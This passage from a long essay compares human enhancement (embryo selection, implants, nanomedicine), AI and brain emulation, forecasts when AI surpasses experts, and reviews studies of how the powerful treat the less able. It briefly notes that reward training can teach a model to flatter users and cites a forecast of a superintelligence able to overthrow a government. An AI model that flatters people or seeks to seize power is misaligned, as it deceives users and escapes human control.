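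| Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive | Clinical use | Three to five years from June 2025 | 2047 to 2049 |
| Three gene and cell therapy societies | Understanding the risks fully | "Much more than a decade" from May 2025 | After 2053 |
| Visscher and colleagues | Editing tens or hundreds of variants | About 30 years from 2025 | About 2073 |

Berry's estimate is of how soon somebody could try, whether or not it would be safe. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already tried by 2018, when he announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no independent doctor has assessed the children.

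No company can shorten childhood, so a child conceived early in 2027 would not become an adult until late 2045. Even if the first enhanced children were remarkable, they would not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. This delay is a problem for Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to organise the Berkeley meeting. He told Undark that artificial intelligence is likely to destroy the world and that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of preventing this.

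### What brain implants can do

Surgeons can put a brain implant into an adult, so there is no eighteen-year wait for a child to grow up. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, gave its first patient an implant in January 2024 and had 21 trial participants by January 2026. Its rival Synchron tested its device in ten people in its first two trials. Surgeons insert that device through a vein in the neck, which avoids opening the skull but means it records less detail.

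Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, is paralysed below the shoulders. Soon after receiving the implant, he could move a cursor by thought, and he used it to browse the web and play chess. Within weeks, most of the implant's fine threads had slipped out of place in his brain, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control. The device restored abilities he had lost to an injury, but people who can use their hands can already do the same things with a mouse.

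In a speech implant trial that Card and colleagues described in 2024, a man with motor neurone disease tried to talk while 256 electrodes recorded his brain activity. A computer turned the signals into words from a 125,000-word vocabulary with about 97 per cent accuracy. He could talk with his family at about 32 words a minute, a fifth of the usual speed of speech. In 2023 other teams had reached 62 and 78 words a minute, no more than half the usual speed, with more mistakes.

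The closest thing to an enhancement comes from memory research. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of brain activity in epilepsy patients who were successfully remembering images, then used electrodes to reproduce similar patterns. The patients' memory scores rose by about 35 per cent. But epilepsy often damages memory, and the researchers compared the patients with their own earlier performance, not with healthy people. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

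No trial has shown that a brain implant can raise a healthy person's ability above the normal human range, and few healthy people have had one. In 2014 the neurologist Philip Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his healthy brain so that he could study how it produced speech. His brain swelled, he temporarily lost the ability to talk, and surgeons removed the electrodes within months. He collected some useful recordings but gained no new ability.

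Engineers will probably make brain implants safer and faster, but a faster implant may not make a healthy user cleverer. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister estimate that people think and act at only about ten bits of information per second, even when typing quickly or solving a puzzle. They conclude that a person connected to a computer by electrodes would communicate no faster than someone using a telephone. If so, a healthy person would risk brain surgery for something a phone already provides.

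Their argument applies to implants that carry messages in and out of the brain. The woman in the town has a device that does part of her remembering, which might avoid the limit. But to build it, engineers would have to know how a brain stores a fact, such as the date of a battle, and how to make a fact on a chip feel like something she already knew. Current devices mostly read intended movements, including those of the mouth, which is much easier. The man with motor neurone disease needs his implant to talk but not to think, so he is barely a hybrid in the sense used here.

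### Robots in the blood and particles of fat

Supporters of nanomedicine have described far larger changes to the body. In 1998 the researcher Robert Freitas published a design for a "respirocyte", an artificial red blood cell about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It would be a diamond-like tank that held oxygen at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure, with pumps and a computer to release it where the body needed it. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. With enough respirocytes in their blood, people could sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for nearly four hours without taking a breath. He later designed a "microbivore" to find and digest bacteria, and a "chromallocyte" to replace all the chromosomes in a cell.

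These are careful designs, with calculations of size, power and heat, but nobody has built one. Manufacturers would have to place billions of atoms in exact positions to make each device, and a single dose would require trillions of devices. The calculations show that a respirocyte might work once built, but not how to make one or how the immune system would react to it.

The nanomedicine that doctors use today is much simpler. Doxil, which US regulators approved in 1995, encloses a cancer drug in tiny bubbles of fat to reduce damage to the heart. Similar particles carried the genetic instructions in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19. These particles have no motors or computers and go wherever the blood takes them. Wilhelm and colleagues reviewed ten years of studies in 2016 and found that typically only 0.7 per cent of injected nanoparticles reached the tumour.

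Researchers have also made devices that are closer to robots. In 2018 a team tested folded sheets of DNA that opened inside tumours in mice and released a protein to block the tumours' blood supply. In 2025 a group in Zurich used magnets to steer small drug capsules through the blood vessels of pigs and the brain fluid of a sheep. The capsules were more than a thousand times as wide as a respirocyte and were meant to treat strokes and tumours.

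The fat particles may do more for human ability than the robots, because they can carry gene editors into an adult's cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used them to treat a baby with a dangerous liver disorder by correcting a single letter of his DNA. If the particles could carry many edits into the brain, adults could change themselves without waiting for a new generation to grow up. At present most of the particles end up in the liver, and Visscher and colleagues cite the brain as an example of a hard-to-reach tissue. Genes also have much of their effect while the brain is forming, so an edit that would help an embryo might do nothing for a forty-year-old.

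### How an enhanced class might form

The size of the gain would matter most. If one group's average IQ were 7 points above another's, a random member of the lower group would outscore a random member of the higher group about 37 per cent of the time. Employers and teachers would have trouble telling who belonged to which group. With a 30-point gap, the figure would be about 8 per cent. That gap would require about a hundred successful edits, or selection over several generations. The clearest early sign of it would be a trial in which selected or edited children differed from their siblings by much more than the few points that the formula predicts.

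Price limits how many people could join such a class. Screening that includes IQ can cost as much as $50,000, NPR reports, plus thousands more for IVF. The same seller offers a package without IQ for about $20,000, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *The practical guide to superbabies*. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Very few families have done so yet. The companies say they have helped to create dozens of babies, or possibly hundreds, while IVF of every kind accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6 per cent of the total.

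Cheaper embryo screening might not make people more equal, because IVF is physically demanding and many couples would avoid it even if it were free. Visscher and colleagues found that gene editing would at first increase inequality in the risk of disease, and would reduce it only once more than half the population had edited genomes. Editing may therefore divide people most at a price that a large minority can afford.

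An advantage must also pass from parents to children to sustain a hereditary class. Children can inherit genetic gains but not implants, so a hybrid class would last only while its members could buy devices for their children. They might well manage it, since rich families already pass on houses and school places.

The size of genetic gains depends largely on whom the children marry. Suppose a family uses selection in every generation and gains 7 points each time. If a family member marries someone without an inherited advantage, their children receive half of the family member's advantage. Spouses tend to resemble each other, with a correlation of about 0.40 for cognitive ability, so the middle row of the table assumes that each spouse has 40 per cent of the family member's inherited advantage.

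| Whom the family marries | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with no advantage | 7 points | 10.5 points | 12.3 points | 14 points |
| People with 40 per cent of the same advantage | 7 points | 11.9 points | 15.3 points | 23 points |
| People with the same advantage | 7 points | 14 points | 21 points | None in this simple model |

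Only the last pattern would steadily widen the gap between the family and everyone else. Even then, if the first child were conceived in 2027 and each generation took thirty years, the third generation would not reach adulthood until about 2105. Real gains would probably slow as the family used up the useful variants it carried. If the family stopped paying for selection and married people with no advantage, its original 7 points would fall to 3.5 in the next generation and to less than 2 in the one after.

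## How machines and copied brains could become non-human intelligences

A family using embryo selection would need generations to get far ahead of its neighbours, but manufactured minds could advance without waiting for children to grow up. They also differ from a very clever person in ways unrelated to intelligence.

### What engineers can do with a mind made of software

The built mind in the town consists mostly of its weights, which a computer can save, duplicate or change. Every new surgeon takes about thirty years to produce, counting from birth. Training the first built mind may take months and cost a fortune, but a second copy needs only more chips and electricity, and it starts work knowing everything the first one knew.

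Copies can work at the same time, and each can run faster on better hardware. The owner can stop the mind on Friday and restart it on Monday without it noticing the gap. If the following week goes badly, he can restore Friday's saved version, erasing everything the mind has learned since. Nobody can do this to the woman with the implant, however much of her memory the device holds.

A built mind also gets its motives differently from a human. A baby starts with hunger, fear and an attachment to whoever looks after it, and parents, friends and teachers shape these over the next twenty years. Developers usually train an AI system to predict human writing, then reward it for behaving as they want. This makes any rewarded behaviour more common, even if nobody intended it. A system rewarded when users approve of its answers may learn to be helpful or to flatter. It could end up without human jealousy,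 but also without the affection that stops most people from hurting a child even when they could get away with it.

Copying makes a mistake in training more serious. If one of a school's forty human teachers is cruel, the other thirty-nine can report him. Forty copies of a single model would probably share the same flaw and might not regard it as a flaw. But engineers who found it could correct all forty in an afternoon.

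### A century of work in 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and proved that it can. Each agent was a running copy of a model that could read documents, run code and send messages to other copies.

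Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running for one agent. A mathematician who worked 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in the same time.

The true total was probably lower. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company moved agents over from other problems after a group of nearly 100 solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. An agent-hour also differs from an hour of human work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or perhaps 30 words, while a person speaks two or three words a second. Much of the agents' text would have been false starts.

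OpenAI organised the work in ways that no university could. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it does not. It pooled the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, the company switched the agents to it, while a mathematics department has no way to quickly replace all its professors with slightly cleverer versions of themselves.

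Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison (2026) reached the same figure by pricing the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems they tried. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour.

People still chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and guided the group that solved it. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach of giving the fluid a smooth push from outside. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been using this approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve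 its models.

Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well, because thousands of agents can try different ideas at once and a computer can check the answer. In this case, the check took another 17 hours. Adding agents would not speed up research that has to wait for a child to grow up.

### Where machines stand at the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach tasks of a full working year in the summer of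 2028.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because people vary so much in how long they take. A task listed as a week long could really be two days long, or more than two weeks. But the doubling time hardly changed, and at the present rate an error of that size would move any forecast by only about four months.

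A bigger problem is that the tasks mostly leave out work that a computer can't check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agar thought that ordinary people should defer to beings who reason better about moral status, but a machine that can settle a famous problem in mathematics may still be a poor judge of moral status.

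Ordinary office work gives less impressive figures too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolated benchmark results suggest that the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 177 times the length at Google, which puts the real figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Another reason may be that requests from colleagues, unlike test questions, often don't make clear what counts as finished.

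Robots are further behind. They have welded cars for decades in factories that engineers arranged around them, but family kitchens aren't arranged for robots. Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could more easily match an adult at draughts than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Copying minds does not help much with physical work, because each copy of a plumber's mind would need its own pair of mechanical hands.

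Until robots improve, manufactured minds will need people to build power stations and replace broken chips. That gives ordinary people some of the bargaining power that the weaker creatures in Hume's thought experiment lacked.

### Copying a particular brain

An AI system learns from the writing of millions of people, whereas a brain emulation would copy one person. *Research Report*, from a 2025 review of the field, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain. An emulation must produce them through the same internal processes. It has to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, account for different cell types and match the timing of nerve impulses.

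The usual plan works as follows:

1. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices with electron microscopes.
2. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a map of the connections, called a connectome.
3. Scientists record activity in living brains to learn how each type of cell responds to signals.
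4. A computer runs a model that combines the map with these responses.

Researchers have got furthest in copying the brains of very small animals. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, since 1986, and models based on it now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, as *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* reports. In 2024 a team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple model in which stimulating the cells that taste sugar activated the cells that extend the fly's mouthparts.

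Forty years after the map of the worm's nervous system was published, nobody has a complete working copy of the animal, which suggests that a map is not enough. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that no one has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. It nevertheless estimates that faithful copies of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

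A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing, or roughly $100–300 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* forecasts that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of a map at $100–300 per neuron | Cost at $1 per neuron |
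|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14–42 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7–21 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $9–26 trillion | $86 billion |

A map of one human brain would cost up to about a quarter of the world's annual economic output at the higher price, while a large government could afford it at the lower one. But human neurons tend to have longer fibres and more connections than a mouse's, so each would probably cost more to trace. Wellcome also thought that photographing a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes five years. A human brain would need about 25,000 microscopes for the same period, even if the work grew only in proportion to the number of neurons. Scientists who expect human brain emulation to happen think it is probably still a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

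Whether the result would have experiences depends on the assumption of multiple realisability, which Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, explains as the idea that the same mental state can occur in different physical systems. The philosopher Ned Block thought this implausible for conscious experience. He imagined a hundred billion people with radios, each playing the part of one neuron, and doubted that the crowd would feel anything, though nobody has a test that would settle the matter.

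If the assumption is correct, an emulation would begin with its donor's memories, affections and conscience. Its motives would come from the donor's birth and upbringing until someone edited them, but it could also copy itself and think faster than any human. The choice of donor would matter enormously, because a town that might be safe with a thousand copies of one person could be in serious danger from a thousand copies of another.

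### Living neurons on chips

Other researchers connect living cells to electronics. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and linked them to the video game *Pong*. The electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The electrodes then gave the cells a regular signal after a hit or random noise after a miss. Within about five minutes the cells kept the ball in play for longer, although they still played badly.

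The dish had more than five times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but it lacked the organisation that lets the insect fly, find food and court a mate. It also had few of the advantages of software, because nobody can save a living culture, copy what it has learned or pause it for a month, and the cells soon die. Neurons on chips may be useful for testing drugs, but for now they seem unlikely to lead to a superhuman mind.

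### AI as a tool for the other technologies

The 2002 report on converging technologies predicted that progress in each field would help the others. By 2026 most of the help was coming from AI. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running continuously for a little over two years. The discovery's importance is uncertain because, as of early October, nobody knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but did not allege deliberate copying.

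In October 2026, Carl Zimmer reported in *The New York Times* that scientists had for the first time treated a patient with viruses designed by AI. The viruses were phages, which infect bacteria.

Brain mapping could gain even more from AI. Correcting the tracing accounts for at least 95 per cent of Wellcome's estimate for the mouse, and AI may soon be able to do this kind of skilled, repetitive work. But better software would not produce the microscopes or the recordings from living brains. Similarly, AI could find useful genetic variants sooner, but pregnancy and childhood would still take just as long.

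### Which would arrive first?

Forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts vary by decades. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel considered an AI system that could outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) gives a much earlier date for a similar achievement. Patel's podcast debate was between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The earliest date in the table is from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and is reported in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

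| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's AI experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Panel's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert | About 20% before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
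| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | A superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |

The panel's dates are conditional on the milestone coming before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Without that condition, the estimated chance of reaching it by 2050 falls from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

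The experts have already underestimated AI once. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because the benchmark does not test judgement and the panel's milestone covers every desk job.

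The first gene-edited children, whose births He Jiankui announced in 2018, will reach adulthood in about 2036, but he edited their genes to try to protect them from HIV, not to make them cleverer. Any children born with the help of the new embryo-editing companies could not be adults before about 2045, and their edits would probably improve their health rather than their intelligence. If Patel is right, superhuman machines will arrive at least fifteen years before those children grow up, and several decades before anyone with a 30-point genetic advantage. Even if machines surpass professionals only by the panel's median date, the oldest of these children will still be in their twenties. Ordinary people would therefore face machines, the most powerful of their descendants, before there were enhanced humans to help them.

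Some people hope that brain emulations could provide large numbers of trustworthy human minds while others develop superintelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines this hope, which fails if emulation takes a few decades and superintelligence takes a few years. Superintelligence could also come before enhanced humans and help create them by designing safe implants for adults.

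### What would narrow the forecasts

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more chips. In that scenario, AI would find more efficient ways to use the same hardware, the improved AI would find more, and the process might continue until ten years of progress took six months. Erdil sees too little evidence to expect this soon.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave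 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Ten years of progress would take about nine years at the lowest estimate and about three and a half at the highest.

Research that ran steadily at twice its old pace would not produce an explosion, because the pace has to keep rising. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A second assessment at the end of 2027 would therefore be very informative. If Anthropic were still working at about twice its old pace, Kokotajlo's forecast would look much less likely, and if it had reached four or five times the old pace, Erdil's would. Outsiders would need to see the evidence, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the material METR found most informative. Naam wants every leading company to publish how its models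 perform on real work, as OpenAI has begun to do.

Tests of judgement would help with the other main uncertainty. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which machines already excel, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. The panel's later dates would be hard to defend if models began to design tests that METR's staff wanted to use and to choose research directions that produced useful results. If the length of the tasks models can complete kept doubling for two more years without improvement in either skill, it would be hard to defend Patel's date of 2030.

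## How people treat those with less ability or power

Nobody can study radically enhanced people yet, so the evidence comes from studies of people with more power or higher test scores than others, and of how humans treat other species. This evidence applies best to the man with altered genes, who would have a human brain and grow up among humans. The woman with the implant would also have a human upbringing, but her device might change what she notices or feels. The built mind might share none of the psychology these studies describe.

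### Power and other people's point of view

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. A third of those who recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The team concluded that power makes people less likely to consider how things look to others.

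The finding became famous, but it depended on about a dozen students who drew the letter so that it read correctly from their own viewpoint, and it has replicated poorly. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the test in person and with American and British participants online. Only the American online group leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean power made no difference, so these results are compatible with a modest effect in either direction or none.

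A larger project repeated another experiment from the 2006 paper, in which people judged whether a colleague would take a message as sarcastic. The powerful and powerless groups differed by 0.77 standard deviations in the original, but by only 0.03 among 2,969 new participants. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication as failed. Spending a few minutes remembering having power probably has very little effect on people, but the experiment did not test the effect of holding power for thirty years.

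According to Prosocial World's *More power leads to more dehumanization*, Jason Gwinn and colleagues randomly assigned about 300 students to more or less powerful roles in two experiments. The students with more power credited the others with fewer of the traits that distinguish people from animals. Because nobody chose a role, any tendency of callous people to seek power cannot explain this result. However, giving someone a low rating on a questionnaire is very different from mistreating them.

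An earlier study by Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel had similar findings. According to The Psychologist, they suggested that dehumanising people helps the powerful make tough decisions without being overcome by the pain they cause. Stapel admitted in 2011 that he had invented data in other research, so this study deserves little weight.

The evidence is better on what people do with power when money is at stake. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let 478 participants act as leaders who decided how much they and their followers earned. A leader could take more by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. Leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to do this. In a second experiment, honest people behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

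The leaders may have thought their followers were fully human and robbed them anyway, because they could. If opportunity is enough to make people exploit others, enhanced people could be dangerous even if they didn't look down on ordinary humans.

### Intelligence, prejudice and contact

Enhanced people would differ from students in powerful roles because many of them would also be cleverer. In 2015, Emma Onraet and colleagues combined 23 studies of about 27,000 people and found that those who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability tended to be less prejudiced, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). If it held for people with a 30-point advantage in IQ, they would be about 0.4 standard deviations less prejudiced on average. A randomly chosen member of the cleverer group would still be more prejudiced than a random member of the other group about 39 per cent of the time.

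The relationship also depends on which groups researchers ask about. In 2016, Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford used data on 5,914 Americans and found that less able people tended to dislike groups whose members had not chosen to belong, such as ethnic minorities, while more able people tended to dislike groups whose members they thought had a choice, such as Christian fundamentalists. Enhanced people might see neighbours who had refused enhancement the way the more able saw fundamentalists.

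*Do we react differently toward bionic devices vs. cochlear implants and wheelchairs?* (Oancea-Matei, Gherguț and Maftei, 2023) cites earlier research that found less racial prejudice among people with high test scores, but more among people who believed they were intelligent. An enhanced person would probably score high and also believe they were intelligent, so these findings don't show whether they would be more or less prejudiced.

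Onraet's result may not carry over to enhanced people, mainly because much racial prejudice rests on false beliefs about what other people are like, and a clever person may be better at seeing that they are false. Enhanced people would be right to believe that ordinary people were slower than they were. Intelligence would not correct that belief, so they would need some other reason to respect ordinary people.

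Enhanced descendants might be less prejudiced against ordinary people if they lived alongside them. Jens Binder and colleagues surveyed 1,143 members of ethnic majorities and 512 members of minorities in Belgium, England and Germany twice, about six months apart. Among the majority, people who had more contact with the minority at the start were less prejudiced later. Prejudice also led people to avoid contact. Contact did little to change the attitudes of minority members, so it may do more to change the attitudes of the stronger group.

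Contact may also affect whether people see others as fully human. *Intergroup Contact and Outgroup Humanization* (Capozza, Di Bernardo and Falvo, 2017) describes a study by Rupert Brown and colleagues that followed people over time. Those who met members of another group often became more willing to credit them with complex emotions such as hope and regret. Capozza and colleagues then tested cause and effect in the laboratory. Italian participants who repeatedly moved a small figure towards Moroccan faces on a screen, while imagining a pleasant meeting, attributed more uniquely human traits to Moroccans than two control groups did. The exercise seemed to work by increasing trust, but it was much less demanding than real contact, such as attending the same school.

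The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice most when the groups have equal status and work towards common goals. Enhanced and ordinary people might lack equal status, and they would have fewer common goals if they went to different schools and did different jobs. Studies of such contact therefore apply best to the first enhanced generation, whose members would mostly have ordinary parents, teachers and friends.

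Beliefs about whether groups can change seem to matter too. In *The tendency to dehumanize, group malleability beliefs, and perceived threat from migrants*, Paskuj and Orosz (2022) asked 505 Hungarians to rate how "evolved" various nationalities were, from 0 to 10. Germans, Danes and Americans averaged 9.2, Hungarians 8.5, and Romanians, Bulgarians and Turks 7.5. People who thought that groups can change tended to rate the last three nationalities higher. Enhanced people might see ordinary people as able to join them if adults could still choose enhancement, but genetic changes that only an embryo could receive would make the difference look permanent.

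The Hungarians also placed richer nations above their own. A group ranked below others may come to accept the ranking, even when it has no basis in biology.

### A human or a cleverer chimpanzee

Research on how people treat animals comes closer to examining a large, real gap in ability. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked Americans which of two dying individuals should receive the only dose of a medicine. In the first study (250 participants), the humans had mental impairments, and some chimpanzees were smarter than some of the humans. In the second (253 participants), both species ranged in ability from the level of an animal to far above that of a normal human.

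| Choice | Save the first | Either is equally right | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired human or cleverer chimpanzee (first study) | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Human or cleverer chimpanzee (second study) | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Human or equally clever chimpanzee (second study) | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Cleverer human or less clever human (second study) | 51% | 47% | 1% |

Even when the chimpanzee was cleverer, 53 per cent of participants favoured the human, but that is too close to half to be sure that most people would. The first study left out people who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower after reading that they were equal, but including them did not change the pattern. A third study, with 559 participants, replaced the chimpanzees with imaginary extraterrestrials. Participants treated an extraterrestrial the same way whether or not its species was usually intelligent.

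These results suggest that being human protects people more than their abilities do, which would help the ordinary woman if enhanced people still thought of her as one of their own.

The last row of the table is less comforting. About half of the participants (51 per cent) would save the cleverer of two humans, although Buchanan assumes that people with different abilities have the same moral status. In the first study, where both humans had impairments, only 32 per cent did so. The 51 per cent is an average over three dilemmas, and in two of them one of the humans had only the mental abilities of an animal, so it does not show how many would choose an enhanced person over a normal adult. Some participants may also have thought that the cleverer patient had more to lose. Even so, people seem less likely to treat humans as equals when a question draws attention to a large difference between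 them.

### If the enhanced see themselves as another species

If enhanced people no longer saw ordinary people as members of their own species, loyalty to species would work against ordinary people. Caviola and colleagues asked 394 people what a rescuer should do with food that could go either to trapped humans or to equally clever trapped chimpanzees. Seventy-nine per cent said the food should go to the humans when the rescuer was human, but 60 per cent said it should go to the chimpanzees when the rescuer was a chimpanzee.

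In a similar study with 214 people, both species had the abilities of a normal human adult. Some 56 per cent thought a human should save a human before an extraterrestrial. When the rescuer was an extraterrestrial, 40 per cent thought it should save its own kind first, 14 per cent thought it should save the human first, and 46 per cent thought it should toss a coin. Many people therefore already accept a principle that would allow a separate enhanced species to put itself first, much as Bernard Williams thought humans could take their own side. The people who favoured a coin toss are more encouraging, but they were judging between species of equal ability. In the study with extraterrestrials, 85 per cent of the participants who had to choose between humans and monkeys favoured the humans.

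A lower rank also weakens protection against sacrifice. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes an experiment in which 918 people considered killing ten healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred others of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), they rated killing humans 2.9 on average, pandas 4.3 and pigs 4.9. This fits McMahan's suggestion that inviolability comes in degrees. But he also thought hardly anyone believes that humans have complete protection, whereas 65 per cent of these participants said that killing the ten humans would never be right, however many it saved. Some might change their minds in a real epidemic. If enhanced people inherited this way of thinking and ranked ordinary people below themselves, they could find experiments on them acceptable without being cruel.

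Enhanced people might or might not rank ordinary humans below themselves. Biologists often define a species by whether its members can breed together, and a few dozen edited genes would not prevent that. But a group that married only its own members might start to call itself a species long before it was one. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, reports that children give humans less priority over animals than adults do, so species loyalty seems to be partly learned. Parents and schools could therefore influence whether enhanced children saw ordinary humans as their own kind. An artificial mind would have no species to be loyal to, and in *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), most AI models put ability first when given dilemmas involving chimpanzees.

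### From forced sterilisation to equal legal capacity

People with intellectual disabilities have lived for centuries under laws written by more able people. Their treatment is probably the closest historical parallel to what ordinary people would face in an enhanced society, because the difference in ability was often real.

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise people they considered "feeble-minded". Officials chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in one of these institutions, for a test case. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. Her lawyer, a friend of the man who had drafted the law, called no witnesses for her.

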